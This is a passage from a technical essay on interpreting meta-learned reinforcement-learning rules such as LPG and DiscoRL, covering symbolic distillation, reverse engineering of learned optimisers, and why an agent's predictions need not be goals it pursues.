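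We can't tell from that difference what the targets in the other games were. If an agent earns 1 at every step forever, its value is 100 at a discount factor of 0.99 and 200 at 0.995. These are both ordinary value functions, but their squared difference is 10,000. On Atari, the outer objective also pulled each target towards the reward plus γ times the next target. This made learning faster and more stable, but any resemblance to the Bellman equation was therefore partly built in.

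### Turning a learned rule into equations or code

One could try to interpret a trained LPG or DiscoRL network by searching for a short formula that reproduces its outputs. *Symbolic Learning to Optimize* (2022) did this for a learned optimiser, a network that turns gradients into parameter changes, and used R² to measure how closely each formula matched the network.

LPG is a much harder case. Goldie and colleagues counted 19 inputs per step in their version, or 380 over a 20-step fragment, and considered a symbolic search over so many variables infeasible. One could keep the part of LPG that compresses each prediction vector to a single number and describe only the computation after it, which would leave six inputs per step, or 120 per fragment. Even that may be too many, since symbolic search already struggled with an optimiser that had eight inputs.

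The same study gave each way of finding an algorithm a subjective rating for interpretability. It rated learned networks and networks trained to imitate them "bad". It rated formulas distilled from networks "medium", because they tend to contain many unexplained constants, and code proposed by a language model "good".

However, the more readable methods also tend to stay closer to what people already know. When Goldie and colleagues gave a language model an optimiser with many unusual inputs, its best proposal was very similar to Adam, the standard optimiser it had started with. The winning algorithms in *RLDISCOVER* likewise rely heavily on known techniques, such as penalties on policy change. A method that starts from known code is especially likely to return something recognisable, so these results don't show that discovered rules in general contain mostly old ideas.

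Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, analysed a network without replacing it. They located fixed points of a learned optimiser's memory and used a matrix to approximate the optimiser's behaviour near them. The sizes of the matrix's eigenvalues gave the timescales of momentum, a standard technique that keeps parameters moving in the direction of earlier updates. Momentum with several timescales already had a name in the literature, though it might otherwise have looked like a discovery. The researchers also found what they describe as new types of learning-rate adaptation.

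The method should carry over to prediction vectors. After the predictions converge under a fixed policy, one could nudge the vector at a later state, measure how the target for an earlier state moves, and collect the results in a matrix like Γ. For a discount factor of 0.995, a nudge 20 steps ahead should give an eigenvalue of about 0.905, and finding one would be strong evidence that LPG had rediscovered ordinary bootstrapping. For the vector at the end of a fragment, LPG's compression limits the matrix to at most one nonzero eigenvalue, which must be real, so the rule could not pass a quarter-turn prediction between fragments this way, at least for small changes.

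### Why a prediction is not automatically a goal

An agent isn't necessarily pursuing large rewards or future entropy just because its learning rule relies on forecasts of them. Training a prediction means making it match its target on experience the agent has already gathered. If an agent forecasts a large reward that never comes, an accurate target lowers the forecast, but this update doesn't make the agent look for a large reward. In a neural network, the update may alter features that the policy shares and so change the agent's behaviour, but nothing makes that change favour whatever is being predicted.

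The agent's learned preferences depend on the policy update, even when the content of its prediction stays the same. Suppose two actions lead to equal rewards, but one leads to more future entropy, and the agent predicts this correctly. A rule that adds the prediction to each action's score will make the agent favour the action with more entropy. A rule that subtracts it will do the opposite, and one that ignores it will leave the agent indifferent.

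A rule can even use a prediction in every policy update without favouring what it predicts. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the rule subtracts the same forecast b from the policy signal for both. The subtraction changes the difference between the actions' scores by −b times a step size when the agent takes the first action, and by +b times the same step size when it takes the second. These effects cancel on average, so the forecast affects how noisy the updates are but doesn't favour either action. The critic's estimate for the current state works this way in A2C.

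MacGlashan and colleagues measure this kind of difference with a quantity they call influence, which is how much the policy update changes when one component of value is removed. A component worth 100 for both left and right has no influence on the choice between them, but one worth 1 for left and 2 for right can determine it. The forecasts that Veeriah and colleagues discovered are even less like goals, because the agent needs them only during training and can choose actions without them.

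Training can also push an agent towards something it doesn't predict. Lu and colleagues found that policies trained with their learned function kept a much higher entropy than PPO's, which they describe as implicit entropy maximisation. Yet the function contained no entropy bonus, and the agents had no output that predicted entropy.

An experimenter could test whether a DiscoRL agent seeks large rewards for their own sake by offering it a choice between one large reward and several small ones with the same discounted total. A consistent preference would show that the rule favours one option, but not that the predictions cause the preference. To test that, the experimenter would also have to swap the predictions for the two options during learning and see whether the preference reversed.
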